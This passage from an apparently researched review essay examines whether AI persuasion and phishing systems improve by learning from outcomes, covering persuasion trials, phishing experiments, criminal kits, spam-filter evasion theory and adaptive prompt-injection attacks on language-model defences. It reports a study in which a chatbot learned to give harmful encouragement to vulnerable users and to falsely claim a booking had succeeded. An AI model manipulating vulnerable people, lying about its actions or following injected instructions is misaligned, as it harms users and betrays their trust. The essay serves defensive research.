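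In one method, the researchers trained open models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive dialogues from their first study. This added only 0.26 points to the average shift, which wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.23$). In the other, a reward model picked each reply from at least 12 candidates, which added 2.32 points to a starting effect of 7.3. This method raised the small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with OpenAI's much larger commercial model, GPT-4o.

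The difference between 0.26 and 2.32 could have several causes. One is that a loop may learn more from failures than from successes, since a reward model can learn from both weak and strong dialogues, while a model that copies is trained only on the best. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the reward model on six times as many conversations. It was a version of GPT-4o, so it may have had better judgement than the open models whose replies it ranked. It could also choose among a dozen replies, while a model trained only to copy had to send the first one it wrote.

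A standard statistical approximation helps to separate these effects. Suppose the candidate replies vary in persuasiveness along a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and the reward model's scores have correlation $\rho$ with their true persuasiveness. Choosing the highest-scoring of $k$ candidates then improves the average reply by

$$\text{gain} = e_k \, \rho \, s$$

where $e_k$ is the average height of the best of $k$ random draws, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for one candidate, about 1.63 for 12 and about 1.87 for 20. Learning from failures can raise $\rho$, and writing more candidates raises $e_k$, but neither helps without the other. A perfect reward model is useless with one candidate, and a thousand candidates are useless if the scores are random.

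The experiment therefore shows that learning from outcomes and choosing among candidate replies work well together, but not how much of the benefit comes from learning from failures. Measuring that would require training several reward models on different mixtures of strong and weak conversations and having each choose from the same number of replies.

The formula may also explain why the method did less for frontier models, the most capable commercial ones. Their average gain was 0.63 points, on top of a starting effect of 9.8. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to these models' more consistent replies, which mean a smaller $s$ in the formula and less to gain from choosing. The second study, with 12 candidates, found no gain ($-0.08$ points), while the third, with 20, found a gain of 0.80. The extra candidates probably explain little of this difference, since moving from 12 to 20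 raises $e_k$ by only 15%, and the two studies used different sets of models.

Personalisation added 0.43 points to a starting effect of 8.5, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Written records of what worked for whom are useful only if people respond differently to the same message. On these political issues, responses apparently didn't differ much, but records could be more useful in phishing, where personalisation has made a larger difference.

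*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025) is the journal version, published in *Science*. Its accepted manuscript gives the same figures as the earlier preprint for copying, the reward model and personalisation, and adds the starting effects. The main change is in how the researchers describe the small effect of personalisation, which they contrasted with "popular concerns" in the preprint and now call real and potentially important at scale.

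An attacker could also gain from other people's training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two were the same size. That gain is larger than the reward model gave any group of models, and OpenAI's customers got it without collecting any outcomes. Newer models are also persuasive without special training. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven on people, in two experiments with 19,145 responses or participants in total, and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. A small attacker may gain more by switching to a better model than by learning from its own results.

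### What happened to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the models' factual claims. The reward model increased persuasion but reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Copying barely changed persuasion but raised that share by 4.89 points. The gap between two versions of GPT-4o was much larger, with the newer version's share 12.5 points below the older version's.

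The most persuasive models and prompts produced more checkable claims per conversation, and many of those claims were wrong. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it didn't become more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims also weren't more persuasive once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. These results fit the view that the errors were mostly a by-product of saying more, rather than the cause of the persuasion.

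The loss of accuracy still matters, because nobody had designed the reward model to favour inaccurate replies. Training on an outcome can change anything the outcome doesn't measure. In the combinations of model, prompt and training that the researchers' analysis found most persuasive, the average shift was 15.9 points and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, against 16% across all conditions. Fraud differs because its central claim is false from the start. A loop that rewards detail could make a scam more convincing but also give a careful recipient more facts to check.

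### Training on winners and losers

Preference optimisation uses failures more fully than copying successful messages does. It trains the writing model on pairs of texts, making the more successful text in each pair more likely and the other less likely. The model can then send its first attempt without a reward model to choose among candidates.

Dalmiere and colleagues tested this method on 835 people. The participants read texts about ten US political questions, such as whether Washington, DC should become a state, and gave their opinions before and after each one. Some groups read texts that an open model with eight billion parameters wrote, with each group's texts coming from a different stage of its training. The model trained first on conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments, and then on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments. Another group read neutral texts, and another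 read texts by GPT-4.

Training on persuasive arguments increased the average change of opinion by 73% compared with the conspiracy stage, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations ($d = 0.30$). The winners and losers added almost nothing more ($d = 0.03$, $p = 0.807$).

Different starting models may explain why copying seemed to help here, when Hackenburg and colleagues found that it hardly did. Hackenburg's team began with models that could already hold an ordinary conversation, while Dalmiere's began with one trained on conspiracy websites, which almost any training on well-argued text might have improved. Dalmiere's study had no group that read texts from the original model, so it can't show whether copying made the model more persuasive than it was before the first stage.

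The result for winners and losers isn't conclusive either. With about 175 people in each group, the data are compatible with a real effect as large as $d = 0.24$. The pairs also came from the same collection of arguments as the previous stage, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. The researchers didn't preregister their plan, which they attribute to an oversight. Still, given this result, it isn't safe to assume that an attacker who saves every failure will end up with a better writer.

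Preference optimisation worked better when the audience was other models. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one language model tried to convince another of a false fact, such as that a writer who had worked in Munich had worked in Paris. The researchers had it try eleven psychological strategies, and none was consistently the best. They then trained three open models on pairs of successful and failed attempts, drawn from 3,000 false facts, and tested them on 1,919 others. The trained models used a wider range of strategies than the originals and succeeded more often with most strategies.

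No person took part in those conversations, so the findings are more relevant to attacks on AI agents than to attacks on people. Even between models, success rates before the training fell noticeably when the researchers reworded the question they put to the listening model.

### Learning whom to manipulate

The studies so far measured average effects, but a loop can also learn to treat some people differently from others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with users simulated by other language models. The researchers repeatedly let a model talk to these users, collected a thumbs up or thumbs down from them for each conversation, and retrained the model on the ratings. The model, Llama 3 8B, already had its developer's safety training and, before the retraining, behaved well in nearly all the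 situations they tested.

In one set of conversations, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire, such as returning to drug use. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. The researchers then made only 2% of the users vulnerable in this way. Background descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other 98% seemed independent and gave low ratings to harmful advice.

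The chatbot learned from user ratings to give harmful encouragement to the 2% of users who were vulnerable and suitable advice to everyone else. It was never instructed to look for vulnerable people. Those users approved of harmful advice and the rest preferred good advice, so the chatbot could please both groups only by telling them apart. The effect persisted when the descriptions didn't say that the vulnerable users were gullible, so the chatbot could use other differences between the groups as cues.

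This kind of learning is hard to notice from outside. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them. Standard tests for toxicity and for excessive agreement with users showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target the 2%. Such tests don't include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but in one case it led to a subtler problem. A chatbot had learned to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. After the filtering, it stopped lying and instead tried to talk users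 out of the trip.

The clearest limitation is that all the users were simulated. They followed instructions about what to reward, whereas real people give fewer and less consistent ratings. The background descriptions also told the chatbot more than a fraudster usually knows about a stranger. A fraud loop would probably need far more data to find a vulnerable 2%, although a long chat with a victim could reveal similar cues. Fraud also offers an incentive that a thumbs up doesn't, because one person who pays a large sum can outweigh hundreds who ignore the message.

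### When the audience learns too

People can also change in response to persuasion. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had participants answer ten quiz questions while chatting with either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn money by persuading them. The persuader was randomly assigned to be honest or deceptive on each question, and participants earned money for correct answers.

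When Claude argued for an answer, participants gave that answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. But Claude's influence declined as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' influence didn't. The researchers link the decline to participants finding out that the AI was unreliable.

Such a decline makes early outcomes a poor guide to later ones. An approach that works in the first few exchanges of a scam conversation may fail once the victim has caught the sender in a lie. This affects mass emails less, because most recipients see only one or two messages from a campaign and have little chance to learn from them.

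## What phishing experiments and criminal tools show

Heiding and colleagues built a phishing tool with all four parts of an attack loop, but their experiment didn't test the update. The tool searches the web for facts about a person, has a language model write an email that uses them, sends the email and records whether the recipient clicks.

The researchers randomly assigned 101 people to four groups, sent each person one email, and report no later round that built on the results.

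| Group | Email | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | An ordinary scam email, edited by the researchers | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | One email that the researchers wrote for the whole group | 54% | 35–72% |
| Automated | A different email for each person, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% | 35–71% |
| Automated with human help | The same, with corrections by the researchers | 56% | 37–73% |

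All three kinds of tailored email clearly beat the control, but their intervals overlap too much to rank them.

The researchers made all the improvements themselves. They wrote and refined the model's instructions, which ran to more than 2,000 characters, before the experiment began, and they did not retrain (fine-tune) a model. They suggest that an AI could later write and update these instructions based on the tool's results.

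The 54% click rate came from a tool that hadn't yet learned from any campaign. The journal version of the study, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), makes this harder to see, because its diagram of the tool ends with a step that includes fine-tuning on outcomes, and its definition of "fully automated" includes adapting campaigns without human help. But it reports the same experiment, in which people still wrote the prompts, and the researchers list fine-tuning as future work.

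### What the click rates measure

The control email is an unusual baseline because the researchers toned it down by hand until email programs accepted it, so that they could measure how people react to phishing rather than how well filters work. All four click rates are therefore for emails that got past the filters, and the control email's 12% is probably much higher than the click rate for all ordinary scam emails sent. The researchers had expected less than 5%.

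The benchmark for human experts has a different problem, a formatting mistake that turned the whole end of the message into one long link in 11 of the 24 emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the email as intended. A loop that learned from these results would probably have copied the mistake. Without it, the experts' click rate might have been closer to 38% than 54%, and the automated emails might have looked better than the experts' instead of equal. But a gap as large as the one between the two groups of recipients would arise by chance about one time in eight, and Heiding and colleagues point out that it isn't statistically significant.

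Personalisation seems to explain much of the automated emails' success. The researchers asked participants why they had or hadn't clicked, which is information real attackers rarely get. About 40% of those in the two automated groups said personal details had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. The sender was the most common reason for suspicion.

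The researchers also judged that 71% of the automated emails needed no changes, compared with 25% of the AI-written emails from a 2023 study. The 2023 percentages are all multiples of 25, so they may come from as few as four emails. If the improvement is real, newer models and a better tool could explain it without any learning from recipients.

### Personalisation on a larger scale

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger study, also without a learning loop, and found that automatic personalisation raised the click rate from 3.9% to 10.0%. Using only email addresses, their software found public information about 3,310 of the roughly 7,700 participants.

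The gain came from the personal details, since generic emails did about equally well whether a person or a language model wrote them. Click rates were highest among people with a low to medium amount of public information. Outcome feedback could therefore correct an attacker who assumed that the people with the most public information were the easiest targets.

Emails that people had personalised did much better still, at 24.2%, so the automatic ones had plenty of room to improve. A loop might close some of that gap by learning which details to mention, but the researchers suggest that more capable models could also raise the success rate.

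Automated emails got a click rate of 54% in the Heiding team's study and 10.0% in the Czybik team's. Heiding's participants had signed up for a study, expected marketing emails and told the researchers their university and field of work, which helped the software find the right person. Czybik's team sent its emails as part of a university's phishing awareness training. The models, prompts and emails also differed. A change in the click rate from one study to another is therefore very weak evidence of whether attackers are learning.

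The difference also matters for estimates of profit. Heiding and colleagues calculate how many people an attacker must target to recover the $16,120 cost of building a tool like theirs. They assume that each successful attack earns $136 and, borrowing from ordinary marketing, that between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to money. Their estimates use their own 54% click rate and a low-wage attacker. Putting Czybik's 10.0% into the same calculation gives very different results:

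| Share of clicks that earn money | People needed at a 54% click rate | People needed at a 10% click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 2,832 | about 16,000 |
| 2.35% | 9,878 | about 69,000 |
| 0.6% | 45,860 | Never breaks even |

In the last row, an email at the lower click rate costs more than it earns. A loop that raised the click rate could make such a campaign profitable, so learning may matter most to attackers whose first attempts work badly. Heiding's team suggests that attackers may have an advantage over defenders partly because they can test and refine attacks quickly. This is plausible, but the team didn't test it in their experiment.

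In their review of earlier work, Czybik and colleagues compare nine studies of AI-written phishing on four criteria: whether the emails were personalised, whether the trial was large, whether it included generic emails written by people, and whether it included personalised emails written by people. The criteria don't cover whether the system learned from its results.

### Hoxhunt's comparisons over two years

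The closest thing to a record of improvement over time comes from Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training. It sends simulated attacks to its customers' employees and counts a click as a failure. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) gives the failure rates for emails by AI and by its red teams, the professionals who write its simulated attacks:

| Test | AI | Red teams | AI rate divided by red-team rate |
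|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% | 0.69 |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.91 |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% | 1.24 |

The company describes this as a 55% improvement relative to humans, a figure it gets by adding the AI's 31% deficit in 2023 to its 24% lead in 2025. But the failure rate for the AI's emails fell slightly between 2023 and 2025. The AI moved ahead because the rate for the red teams' emails fell by almost half.

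Hoxhunt warns against comparing the 2023 rates directly with the later ones, because the method changed. In 2023, the AI was ChatGPT 3.5 responding to a single prompt. By late 2024, it was an agent that received each recipient's role, country and other details. The agent's tasks were to invent new attacks and to improve attacks that people had written, so its results include some human work.

The two later tests are more comparable. The agent sent 70,000 simulated attacks in each, and the rate at which users fell for them rose by about a third in four months, while the rate for the red teams' attacks barely changed. With so many emails, chance is an unlikely explanation. In November the agent did better than the red teams against new users but worse against experienced ones. By March it did at least as well as the red teams against users at every level of experience.

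Hoxhunt attributes the improvement to a continuous process it calls "Evolves", which refined both the model and the prompts, so it's impossible to tell how much came from each. A newer model can be more persuasive without any feedback from its audience, as the two versions of GPT-4o were in the political experiments. Hoxhunt also doesn't report whether its staff or software used earlier clicks to refine the prompts. If they did, part of the rise could come from a real loop, but none of it would if they relied on their own judgement, as Heiding's team did.

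The company also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells both the agent and the training it recommends as protection. The figures may still be right, but to check them, other researchers would need the emails, the model versions and details of how users were assigned.

### What criminal kits offer

Criminals sell phishing kits to one another, and some kits now include feedback and AI. Much of the public information about them comes from advertisements and screenshots, which show what a seller wants buyers to believe. Researchers have better evidence when they can examine a kit's code, and better still when they can trace attacks to the kit.

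SpamGPT is a kit that shows its operator whether test messages reach the inbox. According to Varonis' *SpamGPT* (2025), it costs $5,000 and looks like ordinary email marketing software. Its AI assistant writes messages and suggests improvements. During a campaign, the software counts the emails that servers accept and the emails that recipients open.

The operator learns from test emails whether spam filters catch a message, and learns a little from opens about how victims respond. According to Varonis, the operator still decides what to change when a test email lands in the spam folder.

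The seller guarantees delivery to inboxes at Gmail, Outlook and other large providers. IRONSCALES, another email security company, lists this among the seller's unverified claims in its analysis *SpamGPT*, and adds that no research team had publicly linked a real campaign to the kit. The screenshots are evidence that someone built the testing screens, but they don't show how often the kit's emails reach inboxes or whether anyone improved a campaign with it.

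TheMailer, a kit that appeared in news reports in November 2026, automates the step that SpamGPT leaves to the operator. It rewrites blocked emails until they get through. Udinmwen reports that it costs $6,000, can use six chatbots, including Claude and ChatGPT, and removes patterns that make text look machine-written.

If it works as described, this is a full loop that learns from the filter's feedback. But removing suspicious wording might also make the message less persuasive, and a kit that tracked only whether messages got past the filter wouldn't detect that.

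Other kits advertise AI mainly as a writing aid. Abnormal AI describes a kit called InboxPrime AI, whose generator writes a complete email once the operator chooses details such as the topic, length and tone. Varonis' *Meet Bluekit* (2026) reports on a kit that advertises an AI assistant and more than 40 website templates. Maundrill's *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious* (2026) covers Athena StealthRoute, a phishing service with an "AI Studio". Such features make messages easier to produce but don't by themselves create a loop that learns from outcomes.

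### EvilTokens and the 1,380% figure

Researchers have evidence of actual victims of EvilTokens, a service that criminals rent to break into Microsoft 365 accounts. It uses device-code phishing, in which the victim enters a code on a real Microsoft page and unknowingly approves the attacker's sign-in. Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* reports that one wave of attacks hit 344 organisations and that no two messages were identical.

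The variety of the emails shows that the attackers could personalise messages on a large scale, but not that they were learning. One unchanging prompt could produce 344 different emails if the software gave it different facts about each organisation. To show that the attackers used a loop, researchers would need evidence that the results of earlier messages led to changes in later ones. The dates and texts of the messages, with a record of which succeeded, could provide that evidence.

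Huntress also found that device-code phishing rose by 1,380% between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. Some trade reports misdescribed this figure. The headline of Fadilpašić's *Organised crime operating like a tech startup* (2026) applies it to AI-enabled attacks by the EvilTokens group. The headline of IT Security Guru's *AI-Powered Phishing Attacks Surge 1,380% as Criminal Platforms Render MFA Obsolete* (2026) applies it to all AI-powered phishing, although the article itself refers to device-code phishing. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) correctly describes it as a nearly 15-fold increase in one technique.

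A rise of this size can start from a small base. In its review of email threats in the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft called device-code phishing an emerging technique that hadn't yet reached the scale of other trends. It also counted about 10.7 million attacks that quarter in which criminals impersonated business contacts, most of which began with generic messages that took little effort. The growth of device-code phishing shows that criminals adopted a method that worked. Many of them may have learned about it from one another or rented it, which is a kind of adaptation, but different from software improving its own messages.

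Researchers at Cisco Talos examined a control panel called ARToken, which shares infrastructure with EvilTokens. They found that the panel can call on more than 80 functions, including ones for stealing access, keeping it, reading email and committing fraud from the victim's account. Its code is stronger evidence of what such a service can do than an advertisement, but it doesn't show how often operators used these functions.

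Most of those functions are used after the victim has been deceived. The operator also gets unusually good feedback from victims, because a device-code attack gives access only if someone completes the sign-in. A loop could learn from completed sign-ins instead of clicks. The findings from Huntress and Talos don't show that EvilTokens' software or its customers use this feedback to rewrite their messages.

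The evidence that criminal tools learn automatically is therefore strongest for getting past filters, which is also the easiest thing for them to learn. Axios reports that criminals have generally lacked the money and computing power for the most advanced AI systems. Rewriting a blocked email needs neither, and an ordinary chatbot may be enough.

### How to measure what the loop adds

None of the three phishing experiments separates the effect of learning from other reasons an email might work, such as a good prompt, a capable model or accurate personal details. Researchers could isolate that effect by keeping the model and population the same and giving outcome feedback to only some copies of the system. The AdLlama trial used a similar design for advertising but covered only one round of learning.

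Every copy would start with the same prompt and the same kind of information about recipients. In each round, the researchers would draw new recipients at random from one population and divide them between the two conditions. If $p_{\text{on},t}$ and $p_{\text{off},t}$ are the success rates in round $t$ with and without feedback, the effect of learning after $T$ rounds is

$$L_T = p_{\text{on},T} - p_{\text{off},T}$$

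In the first round the two rates should be about equal, because no learning has happened yet. If $L_t$ then grows from round to round, the loop is improving its messages. Both conditions would face the same changes in filters, news and public awareness, so those changes shouldn't affect the comparison much. Hoxhunt ran its tests months apart, so such changes may have affected its figures.

If the prompt in the condition without feedback never changed, any advantage for the model with feedback could come from rewriting alone. A fairer comparison would let both models rewrite their prompts equally often but give one of them false results, made by shuffling the clicks among the messages, so that it had no useful information about what had succeeded. A third condition with a fixed prompt would show how much rewriting helps by itself.

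Each condition would also need several independent runs of the loop, because a few lucky clicks in the first round may lead a loop to keep a weak approach and build on it for the rest of the experiment. With only one run per condition, a large difference in the final round might reflect that early luck, however many people received the emails. Ten runs per condition would show how much the results vary.

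The experiment would have to be large. If emails without feedback got clicks from 10% of recipients, as the automatic ones did in Czybik's study, the standard formula gives these numbers for the final round alone:

| Click rate with feedback | Recipients needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 15% | about 700 |
| 12% | about 3,800 |
| 10.7% | about 30,000 |

The last row is a relative gain of 6.7%, the same as AdLlama's. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take nearly as many people as Czybik's whole study had, leaving none for the earlier rounds. Variation between copies would raise these numbers. An experiment with groups of 25, like Heiding's, could reliably detect an improvement on a 54% click rate only if the rate rose to about 88%.

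A company like Hoxhunt already sends enough simulated attacks to detect a small difference. If it had split the 70,000 emails in one of its tests equally between two conditions, it could have detected a rise from 2.1% to about 2.4%, ignoring variation between copies. The increase it reported between November and March was more than twice that size. It could also keep the model fixed during such an experiment, which would remove the main uncertainty in its published results.

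The experiment should test the two kinds of feedback separately and together. Some copies would learn only whether a filter had accepted each email, some only whether the recipient had responded, and some both. Recording delivery separately from clicks would show whether a loop had become better at reaching people or at persuading them. The researchers should also count attempts to enter a password, without storing the passwords. They should count reports to the security team too, because a message that gets more clicks but also many more reports could make a campaign less successful.

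At the end, the researchers could compare the learned prompt with the original again, this time on a newer model. If the learned prompt no longer did better, the loop would have found only improvements that the newer model makes without it, and defenders would have more reason to worry about the next model release than about attackers' records of past campaigns. If it still did better, defenders would have reason to guard against attackers' use of those records, because attackers could apply what they had learned on one model to the next.

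## What adaptive attacks on filters and language models show

Criminal tools automate the search for ways past filters more clearly than they automate persuasion, and researchers also understand that search better. They have studied it since the early 2000s, first on spam filters and later on image classifiers and language models. Because these targets are software, researchers can attack the same defence thousands of times and count how many attempts each success takes.

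### The cheapest message a filter accepts

Early research on evading spam filters assumed that the attacker knew exactly how the filter worked. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) instead considers a spammer who sends messages to a test account and sees only whether the filter accepts or rejects each one. The filter rejects the spammer's ideal message, and every change to that message makes it less effective. The spammer wants a message that the filter accepts and that loses as little effectiveness as possible.

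Lowd and Meek describe a message by $n$ features, such as which words it contains. If the ideal message has features $x^0$, sending message $x$ instead costs

$$C(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \, |x_i - x_i^0|$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit. The spammer starts with one message that the filter rejects and one that it accepts. A family of filters is learnable within a factor $k$ if some method always finds an accepted message that costs at most $k$ times the minimum, using polynomially many queries. This means that the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which depends mainly on $n$. With 1,000 features, $n^2$ is a million, while $2^n$ is a number with 302 digits.

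Their main results concern linear filters, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and reject any message whose total exceeds a threshold. Many spam filters of the time had this form. Imagine one with only two features, $u$ for how urgent a message sounds and $v$ for how much it talks about money. It rejects a message when

$$3u + v > 15$$

The ideal message has $u = 4$ and $v = 8$, so its score is 20 and has to fall by 5. The spammer can reduce $u$ by about 1.67 or $v$ by 5. If a unit of each is worth the same to the spammer, reducing the urgency loses a third as much value. If a unit of urgency is worth four times as much, reducing the urgency loses 6.67 and talking less about money loses only 5. Mixing the two changes never loses less than the better one alone.

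The spammer doesn't know the weights or the threshold, but can find the limit for each feature by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. With $v$ fixed at 8, the filter rejects $u = 4$ but accepts $u = 0$ and $u = 2$, so the limit lies between 2 and 4. Each further query halves the remaining range, and ten queries locate the limit to within 0.004. A fixed filter returns the same result for the same message every time, whereas comparing click rates of 3% and 4% takes thousands of messages because people respond differently.

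Lowd and Meek prove that this approach works for linear filters with any number of continuous features. The spammer can use it to get as close to the minimum cost as they like, so $k$ can be any number above 1.

The problem is harder when each feature records only whether a word is present. Even deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But the spammer doesn't need to settle this for every word. If all changes count equally, the spammer can still efficiently find a message that gets past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

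Lowd and Meek tested a version of this method on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In the median run, the accepted message differed from the ideal one by 10 to 34 words, depending on the filter and the list of words the spammer could use. This difference was at most 17% larger than the smallest that would have got a message accepted. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, but they had designed the method to be easy to analyse rather than to use few queries. The medians exclude runs in which the method never got started (16% of runs on one filter and 28% on the other).

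The experiment measured cost by counting changed words, so it doesn't show whether the accepted messages would still have persuaded anyone.

### Evasion without reconstructing the filter

For continuous features, Lowd and Meek's method estimates all the important weights, which largely reconstructs the filter. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that an attacker can succeed without learning most of the filter's behaviour. Its methods search directly for an accepted message that differs little from the one the attacker wants to send.

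The methods also work on any filter whose rejected messages or accepted messages form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Reconstructing the boundary of such a set can take exponentially many queries in the number of features, but finding one accepted message that differs little from the one the attacker wanted to send takes only polynomially many.

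Let $D$ be the number of features and $L$ the number of halving steps needed for the accuracy the attacker wants. If the rejected set is convex, the number of queries grows in proportion to $L + \sqrt{L}\,D$, compared with $LD$ for the earlier method. No method can guarantee success with fewer than $D$ queries.

If the accepted set is convex, the number of queries grows roughly as $D^5$. With 1,000 features, that is around $10^{15}$ queries, nearly three million times the number of emails the Storm pharmacy campaign sent. A polynomial number of queries can therefore still be far more than any spammer could send.

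Some versions of the problem are provably hard. The longer paper by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, also considers a spammer who wants to minimize the straight-line distance from the ideal message. Under that measure, 100 small changes move the message only as far as one change ten times the size. If the rejected set is convex and there are 100 features, getting within 10% of the minimum distance can take more than $10^{37}$ queries. Defenders can't rely on this, because the distance measure depends on what the attacker cares about, not on the filter's design.

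The proofs also give the attacker several advantages. They assume that the filter doesn't change during the search, that it classifies a given message the same way every time, and that the attacker knows which features it uses. They also let the attacker test any combination of features, whereas a real spammer has to write an email that has them. Nelson and colleagues left open whether evasion remains feasible against a filter that learns from the queries. Lowd and Meek had asked a similar question about filters that their operators frequently retrain.

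### The history of broken image defences

During the 2010s, researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it. Others published defences, many of which did well against the attacks that existed at the time. Those defences repeatedly failed against attacks designed specifically for them.

Researchers came to expect every new defence to face adaptive attacks, but defences that failed against them were still published. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences. Their developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them, but those attacks were too weak or incomplete, which shows that how much an adaptive test reveals depends on the attacker who carries it out.

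The pattern continued into the 2020s. *yet another broken defense* (Carlini, 2024) describes an image defence that failed again after each attempted repair. Changing one line of code was enough to break it the third time.

### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers who turned to language models often went back to testing defences on fixed lists of known attacks. They focused mainly on two threats. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model produce something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model acts against its user.

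In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against these threats. Most had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

| Type of defence | How it works | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions or markers that emphasise the user's request or forbid harmful answers | At least 95% success against all three |
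| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96–100% success against all three |
| Detection | Uses a separate model to screen text | Over 90% success against three, 71% against the fourth |
| Secret check | Runs a test whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know | 95% success against one; the attack bypassed the other in every trial |

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks was especially wide for two of the prompting defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

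The attacks all used an attack loop, a cycle of proposing candidate texts, scoring the results, selecting the most promising and updating the search. In some tests a language model rewrote earlier attempts, and in others the researchers retrained the attacking model on its scores. People can follow the same cycle. More than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they defeated every challenge.

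On a subset of the challenges, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the competitors collectively succeeded 100% of the time. This compares one program with hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person did better. The result still differs from that for image classifiers, where simple programs found attacks much more reliably than people could.

The high success rates show that these defences can fail, but they don't measure how often the defences would fail in use. Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought would work best on each defence and deliberately set no limit on computing power. The attack on the detectors also used their confidence scores, which a real service could keep secret. Giving the attacking program a full description of MELON, one of the secret checks, raised the success rate against it from 76% to 95%.

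### Replications and stronger models

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues had already bypassed eight defences against prompt injection in 2025, with attacks that succeeded more than 50% of the time against each.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested seven of the twelve defences that Nasr's team had attacked and found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. On one small open model, the average success rate of the best attack on each defence was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 points. Part of the gap may come from the test cases, because the fixed attacks faced 420 cases and the adaptive ones faced 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

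He and colleagues also trained a model to check whether each action follows from the user's request, using varied attacks generated by another model. Six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time against it. The history of image defences is a reason to wait for independent tests of this result, but it also gives some reason for optimism. Nasr and colleagues point out that the training that did help image models was the kind that kept generating new attacks against the model.

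Short tests can make a defence look stronger than it is. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tried to extract secrets from a model's instructions, making ten attempts per round. After 25 rounds, none of the defended set-ups had given up everything. Five of them then failed between rounds 39 and 277. Each jumped suddenly from almost no leakage to nearly complete disclosure, so a defender watching the score would have had little warning.

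Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for this kind of testing. Some of their results are more favourable to defenders than their summary suggests. In 5,000 attempts, a combination of defences let only fragments leak, even without the output filter that the researchers recommend.

Newer models resist fixed attacks well. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), a standard fixed attack succeeded 0% to 3.6% of the time, depending on the model. Some automated attacks also succeed much less often against strong models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports a success rate of 45.2% against a small open model, but about 5% against OpenAI's GPT-5.

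Whether a strong model appears secure depends heavily on the attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 cooperating AI agents to attack models in 100 invented situations. Agents running on any of three older Gemini models never succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries. Agents running on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded against it in 13% of the situations within 150 queries and in 34% within the full budget of 320.

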